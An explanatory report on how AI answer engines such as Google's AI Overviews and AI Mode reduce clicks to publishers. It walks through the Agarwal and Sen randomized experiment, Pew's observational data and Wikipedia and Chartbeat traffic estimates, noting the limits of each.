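# Answer engines that keep users on the platform instead of sending them to sources

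## How answer engines work and who earns money from a visit

An answer engine is a search engine or chatbot that answers a question in writing, drawing on sources, instead of listing links or above a list of them. Google runs the largest. Its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of some results pages, had over 2.5 billion monthly users by June 2026, and AI Mode, its conversational search interface, had passed one billion, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. ChatGPT and Perplexity answer questions from the web similarly. The source material comes largely from publishers, meaning anyone who puts content online, from a newspaper to Wikipedia or a shop. For two decades, publishers let search engines copy their pages because searchers then clicked through to them, a visit called a referral. An answer engine can give searchers what they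 need without a referral, and the deployer, the company that offers the model to users, may profit from that.

### From the crawl to the answer

Google's current guide for site owners uses the example question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Google starts work on the answer long before anyone types the question. Its crawler, Googlebot, is a program that follows links from pages it already knows and downloads the pages it finds. Google does not promise to fetch every page, since some owners forbid it and some pages require a login. Google then works out what each page is about, groups near-duplicates, picks one page from each group to show, and stores the result in its index, a database that runs on thousands of computers.

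When a question arrives, an ordinary search engine finds matching pages in the index it has already built, ranks them, and shows a list of titles, each with a short description called a snippet. The searcher decides what to read.

An answer engine built into search first has to determine whether to answer. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, Google shows an overview only when its systems judge that it adds something to the classic results, and often it shows none. Google does not publish its criteria, so outsiders have to run searches and record when overviews appear. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. Searches phrased as questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches, and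 political topics produced markedly fewer. Trending searches are not typical, so the overall rate may not apply to everyday use, but a how-to question about a lawn is the kind of search that tends to get an overview.

If it does, a custom version of Google's Gemini model writes several further searches, a step Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn question, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google runs them at the same time through its ordinary index and ranking systems. The model then writes a reply from the relevant passages in the pages that come back, and Google attaches links to pages that support it. Fetching pages when someone asks a question and writing from them is called grounding. It differs from training, in which a developer adjusts the model beforehand on a large amount of text.

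Fan-out changes which publishers the reader sees. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, and they infer that Google uses a different mechanism to select sources for overviews than to rank results. Fan-out alone could explain much of this, since a page that ranks well for chemical-free weeding may not rank for the original question. Some sites therefore gain a mention they would not otherwise have had, while some top-ranked sites now appear below an answer written partly from their competitors' pages.

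Google had already put answers on the results page with featured snippets, which it introduced in January 2014. These boxes reverse the usual listing by showing the description before the link. Publishers feared that people would read the box and skip the site. Google later replied that the boxes did drive traffic and that publishers were sharing tips on how to appear in them. It also wrote that featured snippets "have to work in a way that helps support the sources".

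A featured snippet shows text from one site, so a reader who wants more knows where to find it. An overview combines several sites into new prose, so no single page is the obvious one to visit next. Clicking through can also correct a wrong answer. In one of Google's own examples, a search for how the Romans told time at night returned, for a time, a featured snippet about sundials, which don't work in the dark. The source page explained that the Romans used water clocks at night, but readers had to click through to see that.

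### What a visit brings, and what staying brings

Many news publishers rely on referrals for advertising revenue, as CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) describes. At least 50.6% of the pages cited in the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected carried display advertising, which pays only if someone loads the page. A visit can also lead to a subscription or a sale. Product reviewers often depend on affiliate links, which pay a commission when a reader follows one to a shop and buys something. A newsletter sign-up may be worth more than any of these in the long run, because the publisher can then reach that reader without a search engine.

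Wikipedia sells no advertising, but its visitors may donate or edit. *Good Question!* (2026) recounts that Taraborelli named the "paradox of reuse" in 2015: the more useful a community's content becomes to outside systems, the less reason people have to visit the community and take part.

Google, as the deployer, sells advertising on the results page itself, and Xu and colleagues found that pages with overviews still carried sponsored results, sometimes above the overview. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said in October 2025 that some searches do produce fewer ad clicks, but that people search more and ad revenue has stayed roughly stable, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI Overviews*. Google had told investors that summer that overviews increased the kinds of queries that show them by over 10%, according to Search Engine Journal. *Impact of AI Search Summaries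 on Website Traffic* (2026) also lists user-interaction data and bargaining power among the things that could shift from publishers to the platform. For example, the gardening site's owner doesn't see the follow-up questions a reader types into AI Mode.

A deployer can also charge users directly. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models the choice between putting ads in answers and leaving them out to win subscribers, both of which keep the user with the deployer. In the model, the best policy is to show an ad only when its immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free reply. This means showing more ads when they pay well or bother users little, and fewer when subscriptions are worth more.

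Even the links in an answer can keep users on the platform. The founder of Zyppy, a search consultancy, asked Google whether the power-tool maker Milwaukee offers a lifetime warranty. *How AI Overviews Shift Traffic From Publishers to Google* reports that the four links in the overview opened further Google searches, one with a full page of battery advertisements, and that none led to an official warranty page. This was a single search by a critic of Google, and Google says it has since added more links to outside sites within its answers.

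The table sets out the payoffs for a question that the deployer could either answer in full or refer to a source.

| | Answer in full | Refer to the source |
|---|---|---|
| **User** | Saves time; may miss context and the chance to check | Spends time; gets the whole page and sees who wrote it |
| **Deployer** | Keeps the user for the next query, the next ad or a subscription; keeps the data | Loses the user for now; helps to keep its sources in business |
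| **Publisher** | Gets a citation and few visits | Gets a visit, with whatever it earns from one |

The deployer decides which column applies. Users have some say because they can choose a filter that shows only links, but Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says they cannot turn overviews off. The publisher's row depends on how many people still click through, and a randomized experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found 38% fewer organic clicks with overviews. Results within the first column also depend on how the platform credits publishers for its answers. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) models this choice and finds a tradeoff between users' welfare and publishers'.

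For some questions, the interests of the user, the deployer and the source align. Suppose someone asks for the date of the next full moon, and the answer comes from a public observatory that publishes its tables to inform people. The user wants one line, the deployer is glad to supply it, and the observatory has done its job whether or not anyone visits. If the date comes instead from a moon-calendar site funded by advertising, their interests conflict, because the site needs visits to earn money.

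In the lawn question, the interests of Google, the publisher and the user can conflict. Suppose the most useful page belongs to a gardening site that paid someone to test herbicides and earns a commission when readers buy one. A full answer benefits Google, which gets the follow-up searches and can sell herbicide makers ads beside them. The site paid for the tests but gets only a citation. The summary may be all the user needs, or it may leave out that the recommended product also kills their type of grass.

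### What Google says it owes publishers

Google disputes that its gain is the web's loss. Reid (2025), in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, wrote that "Search's value exchange with the web remains strong". Reid reported that total organic clicks from Google to websites were relatively stable year over year, and that slightly more of them were "quality clicks", from which the user does not quickly return. Reid said people may stop at the answer to some questions, such as one about the full moon, but still click on many others to dig deeper or to buy. Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, also said outbound clicks were stable that December, in Cyprus Mail's *Google executive sees AI search as expansion for web* (2025).

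Neither published the counts. Even at face value, a flat total spread over a growing number of searches means fewer clicks per search, and Reid concedes in her post that some sites lose traffic while others gain. An unnamed former senior Google executive was blunter about the commercial logic, telling Bloomberg that traffic to publishers was "kind of a necessary evil", according to Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google exec*. That is one person's view, not a statement of policy. In an older document, *Ten things we know to be true*, Google says its goal is to have people leave its website as quickly as possible. The passage is about speed, so a user who reads an overview and closes the tab without visiting another site also meets that goal.

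### Gaining now and losing later

A user who gets a full answer about the lawn loses nothing that afternoon, but if the gardening site stops paying for tests, there will be less information for next year's answers. No single user can prevent this by clicking, because one visit earns the site almost nothing. Deployers face a weaker version of the same problem, since if one of them sends more visitors to the site, its rivals can also use the pages funded by revenue from those visits.

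The damage could also take a while to reach readers. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) models a market in which moderately reliable AI forces producers to cut prices to keep their audience. Consumers benefit and producers' margins shrink, but the content doesn't change until the AI's reliability passes a threshold. Some consumers then leave despite the lower prices, and producers begin to adapt their content to those who remain.

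The best-documented case is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions fell from 108,563 in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, to 25,566 in December 2024. The paper treats AI as having accelerated the decline, not as its sole cause, partly because the company laid off staff in October 2023. That evidence is weak, since ChatGPT was by then eleven months old. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) reports a more telling comparison by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that question volume dropped by about a quarter in six months relative to similar platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT.

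Easy questions were the first to decline on Stack Overflow. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) graded 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after it, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%, though of a much smaller total. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in topics on which Stack Overflow already had plenty of material. The early loss is therefore milder than the totals suggest, because the public record probably has good answers to many of the questions that people no longer post. The loss will matter more as software changes and the old answers become outdated.

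*Cognitive Commons* objects that the reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis instead of vanishing, and the Stack Overflow figures cannot rule this out. But people searching the open web can't find a fix that someone worked out in a private chat, and the deployer may have the only copy. Communities also differ in how much they shrink. *Good Question!* cites work that found no comparable drop in Reddit's programming forums, where social ties are stronger, and other work that found photographers on Unsplash uploaded less and left at higher rates after their pictures went into an AI training dataset.

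### The older ways to refuse

Publishers could refuse some uses of their pages well before 2026, but most of the tools dated from when search engines returned lists of links. Publishers use a robots.txt file to specify which pages crawlers may fetch. They can put other rules in the page itself, and Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* describes their effects. They can also list the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to limit certain AI uses, although it has no separate crawler.

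| Control | Effect on ordinary results | Effect on AI Overviews before 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt block on Googlebot | Google cannot read the page | Google cannot read the page |
| noindex | Page disappears | Page disappears |
| nosnippet | Link stays, without a text description | Page no longer serves as direct input |
| max-snippet | Description has a maximum length | Same limit on direct input |
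| data-nosnippet | Marked passage drops out of the description | Marked passage drops out |
| Google-Extended | None | None |

The last row caught publishers out. In late 2024 Google defined Google-Extended as covering its Gemini apps and Vertex AI, a service for developers, with no effect on Search. AI Overviews belonged to Search. A newspaper could therefore turn away Gemini and still supply the overviews, and a Google DeepMind vice president confirmed in court that the search division could train its models on pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. (Google-Extended now also limits training of the models behind AI answers in Search, according to Google's *Search generative AI control*.)

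That left nosnippet as the least damaging way to opt out, although it removes the description that gives people a reason to click the link. Sites had faced the same problem with featured snippets, because using nosnippet to stay out of the box also removed their ordinary description. *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2025) describes a 2019 Google experiment in which even a moderate version, with titles and web addresses but no text preview, cut traffic to news publishers by 45%. Google was arguing against press legislation at the time and had a strong incentive to publicize a large loss, but a loss of that size also makes nosnippet a poor remedy.

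Google had considered several alternatives, which were listed in slides from April 2024 that came out in the US antitrust case over its search monopoly. One would have let publishers keep their pages out of displayed AI answers while staying in ordinary results. Another would have let them refuse grounding, and the slide text in Search Engine World's *Googles 5 Options and How it Decided to Force Websites into AI* marks that option as a "hard red line". The slides recommended pointing publishers to nosnippet without a public announcement. They advised against calling it an opt-out from grounding because grounding was "evolving into a space for monetisation".

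Google said the document was an early list of options and did not reflect actual decisions, according to NDTV's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*. Reid testified that letting publishers choose feature by feature would require a separate model for each feature, which would take much more hardware and be much slower. That may well be true, but it is a weaker reason for refusing a single switch that covers all the AI features. In June 2026 Google began testing such a switch with some British site owners, who can now opt out of AI answers and grounding without losing their ordinary ranking.

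## An experiment that hid AI Overviews from searchers

How many visits publishers lose to an AI Overview depends on what searchers would have done without it. Some people who read the overview and leave would have left without clicking anyway. For example, they could have found the date of the next full moon in the description under the first link. The surest way to measure the loss is to hide overviews from a random group of people and compare their clicks with everyone else's. Google has the means to do this with millions of users, and two outside researchers did it with about a thousand in early 2026.

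### What Pew learned by watching

The best-known earlier estimate came from observation alone. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025 for Pew Research Center. Recruiters sampled home addresses to make the panel as representative as possible, and its members installed tracking software on their own devices. They loaded Google results pages 91,121 times that month, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview.

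People clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview. On pages with one, they clicked a result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the overview on about 1%. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview, compared with 16% of pages without one. Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

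The Pew researchers say their data can't establish cause. Google decides which searches get an overview, and it favors questions, many of which have short answers that people would get from the results page even without an overview. The researchers adjusted for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits, and the gap remained. But two searches can look alike and still differ in what the searcher wants. For example, "how old is the pope" and "how safe is my boiler" are both five-word questions that start with "how", but only the second is likely to lead someone to read a page.

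To learn which searches had produced overviews, the researchers collected the results pages again on April 10 and 11. Google may have changed some of them since March, so some searches may have been misclassified. Such errors usually make the difference between two groups look smaller, so the real gap may have been larger than the one measured.

### How the researchers hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem by randomly assigning who saw overviews. They recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. Their browsing history also had to show visits to at least 25 different sites in the previous 20 days, to screen out people who mostly fill in surveys.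 Of 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 entered the study. PPC Land reports that 19 people were turned away because they rate search results for Google.

Each participant installed a browser extension, a small program that runs inside Chrome and can alter pages before the user sees them. The extension recorded searches and clicks for two weeks, and it treated three groups differently:

- For 396 people, the control group, it left Google alone.
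- For 374 people, it deleted every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- For 295 people, it sent every search to AI Mode.

People may act differently if they know what a study is about, so it mattered that the second group not notice that overviews were hidden. Pages took almost the same time to load in the first two groups, about two seconds. In the closing survey, more than 95% of both groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that Sen later said only one participant had guessed the study was about overviews. Radsch, who directs a media-policy center at the Open Markets Institute, was the discussant when the authors presented the study.

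The design also allows a check, because Google showed no overview on more than half of all searches, and the extension had nothing to delete on those. If the people with hidden overviews had clicked much more on those searches too, something other than overviews would have been affecting clicks, perhaps a chance difference between the groups.

### What happened to the clicks

The table gives the group averages from the paper's April 2026 draft, which covers 70,132 searches. An outside click goes from the results page to another company's site through an unpaid link, including a link inside the overview. A zero-click search has no outside clicks.

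| | Overviews left alone | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Ad clicks per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Searches that triggered none** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |
| Ad clicks per search | 0.05 | 0.06 |

For every hundred searches with an overview, people visited outside sites 38 times, 38% less than the 61 times they would have without it. The share of zero-click searches rose by 18 percentage points, an increase of a third. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups differed by no more than chance would explain.

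The June revision of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) barely changed the results. The revised figures are 39.8% fewer outside clicks with AI Overviews than without them (an average of 0.37 against 0.62) and 34.5% more zero-click searches (73% against 54%).

In searches that led to at least one click, people opened an average of 1.3 to 1.4 sites, whether or not they saw overviews. Overviews therefore reduce clicks mostly by increasing the number of searches that end without a click, and do little to reduce how many sites people open once they click.

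The revision adds further evidence for the result. After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the first two groups. Clicks fell in the group that regained overviews and rose in the group that lost them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. By then participants had received their final payment and only about 60% still had the extension, so the swap is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it makes it less likely that chance differences between the groups explain the result.

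Citations inside the overviews made up for little of the loss. Agarwal and Sen wrote in an article on the findings' policy implications that these citations brought about 8% of outside clicks. That is roughly three visits per hundred searches, shared among all the cited sites, while the overviews removed about 25. The totals above include both figures, so the 39.8% is publishers' net loss after clicks from citations.

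The experiment also allows a check on Pew's approach of comparing searches that had overviews with searches that didn't. If Agarwal and Sen had made only that comparison, within their control group, they would have found 0.38 clicks against 0.63, a gap of 40%. The effect they measured by experiment was 38% in the April draft. Without overviews, the searches that Google picks for them would therefore have drawn nearly as many clicks as the rest, so the bias that Pew could not rule out was small in this sample. This doesn't confirm Pew's own figures, which come from a different group of people nearly a year earlier. The click levels aren't comparable either, because Pew recorded only the next thing a person did after each page load.

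### What Google gained

Ad clicks held steady while publishers' clicks fell. This fits Reid's statement, reported by Search Engine Land, that ad revenue has stayed roughly stable, though the experiment could only have detected a large change in ad clicks. People clicked an ad about twice per hundred searches with an overview, and Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that detecting smaller effects would require more data. They had planned for about 1,500 participants, according to *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the plan they filed before the study began. The shortfall hardly matters for the main result, since they had calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks, but it matters more for ad clicks because they are so rare.

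Radsch reads the findings as a transfer of value from publishers, who lose visits they would have made money from, to Google, which keeps attention it sells through ads. The loss to publishers is well supported, but the experiment found no rise in clicks on ads or on Google's other features, such as image results or suggested searches. Google may still gain in ways that two weeks of click data don't capture, for example by keeping people from moving to ChatGPT. Eric Seufert, an industry analyst who interviewed both authors for a podcast, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, recalled people at Google defending overviews on the grounds that their own business was under threat.

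### Where the overview sits, and what people ask

More than 80% of overviews appeared at the top of the page, and nearly the whole effect came from those. With an overview at the top, people made 0.32 outside clicks per search, against 0.60 when the extension hid it. With an overview lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 per search to 0.12 when an overview was at the top.

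The experiment can't show whether moving overviews down the page would preserve visits to publishers' sites, because Google chose the positions. Google may place overviews lower on searches where people are set on visiting a site, and those people might ignore an overview anywhere. In the interview with Seufert, Agarwal suggested trying a lower position, a preview of one or two lines, or a button that opens the overview on request. Someone would have to randomize those designs to learn their effects, and Agarwal doubted that Google would give up the top position without regulation.

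The effect also varied by type of search. Informational searches, where someone wants to learn something, made up 71% of the total, and hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks to each one that had triggered it. The researchers found no clear effect on navigational searches, where someone wants a particular site, or on transactional ones, where someone wants to buy or do something. Overviews also appeared on only 15% of navigational and 6% of transactional searches, compared with 53% of informational ones, according to Search Engine Journal. A site that explains lawn diseases is therefore much more exposed to losing clicks than a shop that sells mowers, although the estimate for the shop is rough because so few shopping searches triggered overviews.

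Differences between people were smaller. Hiding overviews added about 0.32 clicks per search for participants over 37 and 0.18 for younger ones. The increase was also larger for people who were comfortable with AI tools, perhaps because they are more willing to accept an overview's answer. Gender, race and trust in AI made no clear difference. The two differences were modest and came from five comparisons, so either could be due to chance.

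### The effect on all searches

The 38% applies only to searches with an overview, and a publisher's traffic comes from other searches too. In the April draft, overviews appeared on 42% of searches, and people in the control group made 0.63 outside clicks on each of the rest. The average over all searches is then:

- with overviews: 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.53 clicks per search
- without overviews: 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.62 clicks per search

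That is a fall of roughly 16%, though other ways of calculating it give somewhat different figures. Comparing the two groups' averages over all searches, 0.52 and 0.64, gives 19%, but this includes the small gap on searches without overviews, which was probably due to chance. Comparing total clicks per person over the two weeks gives about 14.5%, partly because the people with hidden overviews happened to search a little less.

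The result depends heavily on how often Google shows overviews, and estimates of that vary with the searches researchers use. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) got overviews on 51.5% of queries meant to represent what real users ask. Agarwal and Sen cite a study by Aral, Li and Zuo that found 67% on a curated set. The table shows the result for these shares and for the 18% that Pew found in March 2025, with clicks per search held at the values in the April draft.

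| Share of searches with an overview | Clicks per search without overviews | Clicks per search with overviews | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.63 | 0.59 | 7% |
| 42% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 16% |
| 51.5% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 19% |
| 67% | 0.62 | 0.46 | 25% |

The lower rows are calculated as if each new overview would reduce clicks as much as the existing ones do, which may be too pessimistic. Google already shows overviews for about half of informational searches, so some of the new ones would have to appear on searches for a particular site or a product, where the experiment found no clear effect.

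More searching could also offset fewer clicks per search. Reid wrote that overviews lead people to search more, and at the 42% share they would need to make about 18% more searches to restore publishers' visits. In the experiment, people who saw overviews made an average of 98 searches over the two weeks, about five more than people who didn't. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error includes both no increase and one well above 10%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the paper's statement that search frequency did not change.

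Publishers lost clicks whether or not overviews led people to search more, because the two-week totals already include any extra searches. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made an average of 16 clicks to outside sites over the two weeks, compared with 23.5 for people who didn't. Overviews might still build a searching habit over months, which a two-week study would miss.

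These results come from paid volunteers on desktop computers in one country. Radsch expects the losses to be worse on phones, where an overview fills more of the screen. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Whether the lost clicks were worth having

Google's main reply to figures like these is that the missing clicks were low-quality. Reid said in April 2026 that overviews mostly cut "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, sees a fact and goes straight back, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. Reid argued that someone who wanted to read an article for five minutes still wants to. Google hasn't released the data behind these claims.

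The June revision tests the claim that overviews mainly remove bounces. If they do, hiding them should bring the bounces back and make the average visit in that group look worse. In both groups, people used the back button to return to the results after about four in ten clicks, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction, Search Engine Journal reports. Time on the site did not differ measurably either.

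A rough calculation shows that this result is far from Google's account. People with hidden overviews made 0.62 clicks per search, of which 0.25 were extra. If even half of those extra clicks had been ten-second visits, such visits would have made up about 31% of the group's total. The actual figure was about 18%, the same as for everyone else. AI Overviews therefore reduced bounces and the visits publishers most want by about the same proportion.

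The two sides may disagree partly because they measure different things. Reid compared the count of "quality clicks" across all of Google Search from one year to the next. That count could rise even if overviews reduce good visits, as long as searching grew for other reasons. The experiment compares searching with and without overviews during the same weeks, so it is more direct evidence of what overviews do.

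Google may also define quality more broadly. Sen conceded to Seufert that the extension could not record whether people bought anything, and that clicks from citations inside overviews were too few to analyze separately. Readers who arrive through a citation may be unusually keen to buy, but their clicks are about 8% of the total, so each would need to be worth several times an ordinary visit to make up for the rest.

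Google has since published some click data, but it doesn't settle the question. In December 2026, Google began to show site owners how often people click their links in its AI features. It said that half of the sites that appear in those features daily have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026) did not find this on most of the sites he checked in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, and pointed out that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced. A site could have a high click-through rate in the few overviews that cite it and still lose far more visits from the search results below.

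### What equal satisfaction means

Publishers' losses might be justified if overviews made searching much better. So at the end of the two weeks, the researchers asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The averages were about 4 on all three questions, with no measurable difference between people who had seen overviews and those who hadn't. More than 90% of participants answered, and they had already been paid, so they had little reason to inflate their ratings.

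The study could have missed small benefits to users, so Radsch's headline that overviews "Give Users Nothing" goes too far. At the rates in the study, a person would see about 41 overviews in two weeks. If each one saved 15 seconds, the total would be about ten minutes. Few people would remember that when asked to rate Google as a whole, especially since most of their searches had no overview. Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert that the survey might miss small gains in convenience because it came at the end and relied on self-reports.

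A better test would measure how long people take to get what they came for, including time on the results page and on the sites they visit. The researchers planned to measure part of this, listing time on the search page and time on the clicked page among their main outcomes, but the April draft has no result for either. Time on the search page would be hard to interpret alone, since reading an overview takes time there but may save time elsewhere.

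Participants could scroll past the overview, yet in 18 of every hundred such searches they stayed on the results page when they would otherwise have visited a site. Many presumably got what they needed with less effort. People without overviews were just as satisfied, but they had to open more pages.

Agarwal's own explanation is that people tend to use whatever is at the top of the page, and are just as happy with the links when the overview is gone. If so, people click less mainly because of where Google puts the overview, and the drop in clicks is weak evidence of what they prefer. The two explanations could both be partly right, and the experiment can't separate them.

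The survey makes a large benefit from AI Overviews hard to believe. People sent to AI Mode gave much lower scores, so the survey could detect a big change in experience. Almost nobody noticed that overviews were gone, which would be odd if people had come to depend on them. A small time saving is still plausible, and it could add up across Google's users. The survey also doesn't show whether people came away correctly informed, because someone who believes a wrong answer may be satisfied with it.

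### Why the AI Mode results are only suggestive

Participants the extension sent to AI Mode made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people who saw Google as usual, according to PPC Land's account of the revision. In the April draft, 70% of their searches ended without an outside click, compared with 60%. They rated both their satisfaction and the quality of the information at 2.9 out of 5, more than a point below the other groups.

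These numbers are less reliable than the rest because many people left the AI Mode group, either by uninstalling the extension or by adding a second one that forces Google to show a plain list of links. Participants were assigned to the group at random, but they chose whether to stay. Those who most wanted to visit websites had the strongest reason to quit, which would leave behind people who click less and make AI Mode look worse for publishers than it is. The ratings are probably too favorable to AI Mode, since the people who disliked it most were the most likely to have left before the survey.

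Searches were also hard to count in AI Mode because it is a conversation, and a follow-up message may be a new question or just a thank-you. The researchers treated each conversation as one search and counted every click made during it. This overstates clicks per search when someone asks several questions, so the true gap could be larger than the one they report.

The extension also sent every search to AI Mode, even when someone only wanted their bank's login page. People who choose to open AI Mode probably ask it longer questions and like it better, and they may click more or less than these participants did.

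## How much traffic Wikipedia and news publishers have lost

Reported traffic losses range from about 5% for Wikipedia to 89% for the *Daily Mail*. The Wikipedia figure comes from two academics who used public data and had an unusually good comparison group. Most of the organizations behind the larger figures wanted something from Google or had a product to sell. Unlike the experiment, which counted clicks as people left Google, publishers count visits to their sites, and those totals also depend on the season, the news, Google's ranking rules and how many people now ask a chatbot instead.

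### The same articles in three languages

Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but didn't start rolling them out in the European Union until early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan of the University of Washington, uses that delay to compare language editions of Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes the number of visits each article receives from search engines each month, separately for each language. The data don't show where readers live, but about 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, while about 77% of the German edition's comes from Germany and the same share of the French edition's comes from France. So during 2024, many readers of the English edition saw overviews, while most readers of the German and French editions did not.

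The researchers matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French ones. They compared the five months before the American launch, December 2023 to April 2024, with the eight months from May to December 2024. Both versions of an article have the same subject, so an event that sends people to one often sends people to the other.

| Average monthly visits from search, per article | Before | After | Change |
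|---|---|---|---|
| English articles matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German versions | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English articles matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French versions | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Search visits fell in every edition, perhaps partly because the later months include the summer. To separate the effect of overviews from the rest of the 15.7% fall in visits to the English articles, a difference-in-differences calculation uses the German versions to estimate what would have happened without overviews. Visits to the German versions fell by 10.8%. With the same fall, the English articles would have averaged 3,764 visits a month. They averaged 3,559, which is 5.45% fewer. The same calculation with the French versions gives 4.82%.

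The researchers got the same two results from a regression with a separate baseline for every article in each language. Averaging the two results, they estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

### How far to trust the 5%

That 5% figure includes many readers who never saw an overview, because most readers lived outside the United States and Google showed overviews on only some American searches. If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits would have fallen by 12% to 14%. The true American figure is probably lower, because Google extended overviews to Britain and several other countries from August 2024, and some of the loss would have come from those countries.

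The calculation also assumes that, without overviews, search visits to the English and European versions would have changed by the same percentage. The researchers tested this by treating March 2024 as the launch date, and found no fall. Before the real launch, English traffic had been gaining slightly on French. If that trend would have continued without overviews, the loss relative to French was closer to 11% than 5%, though five months is a short period for projecting a trend.

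They also calculated that the result would remain distinguishable from zero if the editions drifted apart for other reasons by less than 40% of the largest monthly drift before the launch, or 35% for French, in each month. The researchers consider this robust because eight such drifts in a row could add up to a lot. The margin still seems fairly thin for a year as eventful as 2024. Germany hosted the European football championship and Paris the Olympics, which may have drawn extra German and French readers and exaggerated the English loss. The American election may have hidden part of it. English speakers may also have taken up ChatGPT faster, which the calculation would count as an effect of overviews.

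A third comparison used 315,054 articles with Japanese versions and stopped in July 2024, because Google launched overviews in Japan the next month. It found a fall of 16.5%. English visits had dropped by about 15%, much as in the other comparisons, but Japanese visits had risen by 1.5%, so the estimate depends mainly on how visits to the other edition changed. The researchers prefer the European results because earlier work found that Americans, Germans and French people look for information online in similar ways, and they use the Japanese result only to support the direction of the effect. That is sensible, but the European estimate of about 5% is less certain than the two decimal places reported for it suggest.

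The estimate also leaves out the additional articles people would have clicked through to if they had reached Wikipedia. Such clicks from one article to another make up about 40% of the site's traffic. The estimate also ends in 2024, before Google showed overviews as widely as it does now. For 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that total human page views fell roughly 8% and blamed generative AI and social media, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. That figure has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall either factor caused.

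### Counting visits to news sites

Most of the news industry's figures compare one period with another, as the 15.7% does. The largest dataset belongs to Chartbeat, which sells traffic analytics to publishers and counts page views on thousands of client sites. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Smaller sites lost far more of their search traffic than larger ones:

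| Daily page views | Change in traffic from search |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
| Over 100,000 | −22% |

It is unclear whether these falls happened over one year or two. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), which reported Chartbeat's data as an exclusive, gives the period as two years, but Chartbeat's own chart labels the falls as year over year. A 60% loss in one year would be far more alarming than the same loss over two.

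Chartbeat thinks that well-known names protect large publishers. The experiment partly supports this. It found no clear effect of overviews on searches for a particular site, and people are more likely to search for the *New York Times* by name than for a small gardening site. Chartbeat has a mixed interest in the result, because it tells publishers that the outlook is less dire than other reports suggest, but also that they must get existing readers to return, which its products help them do.

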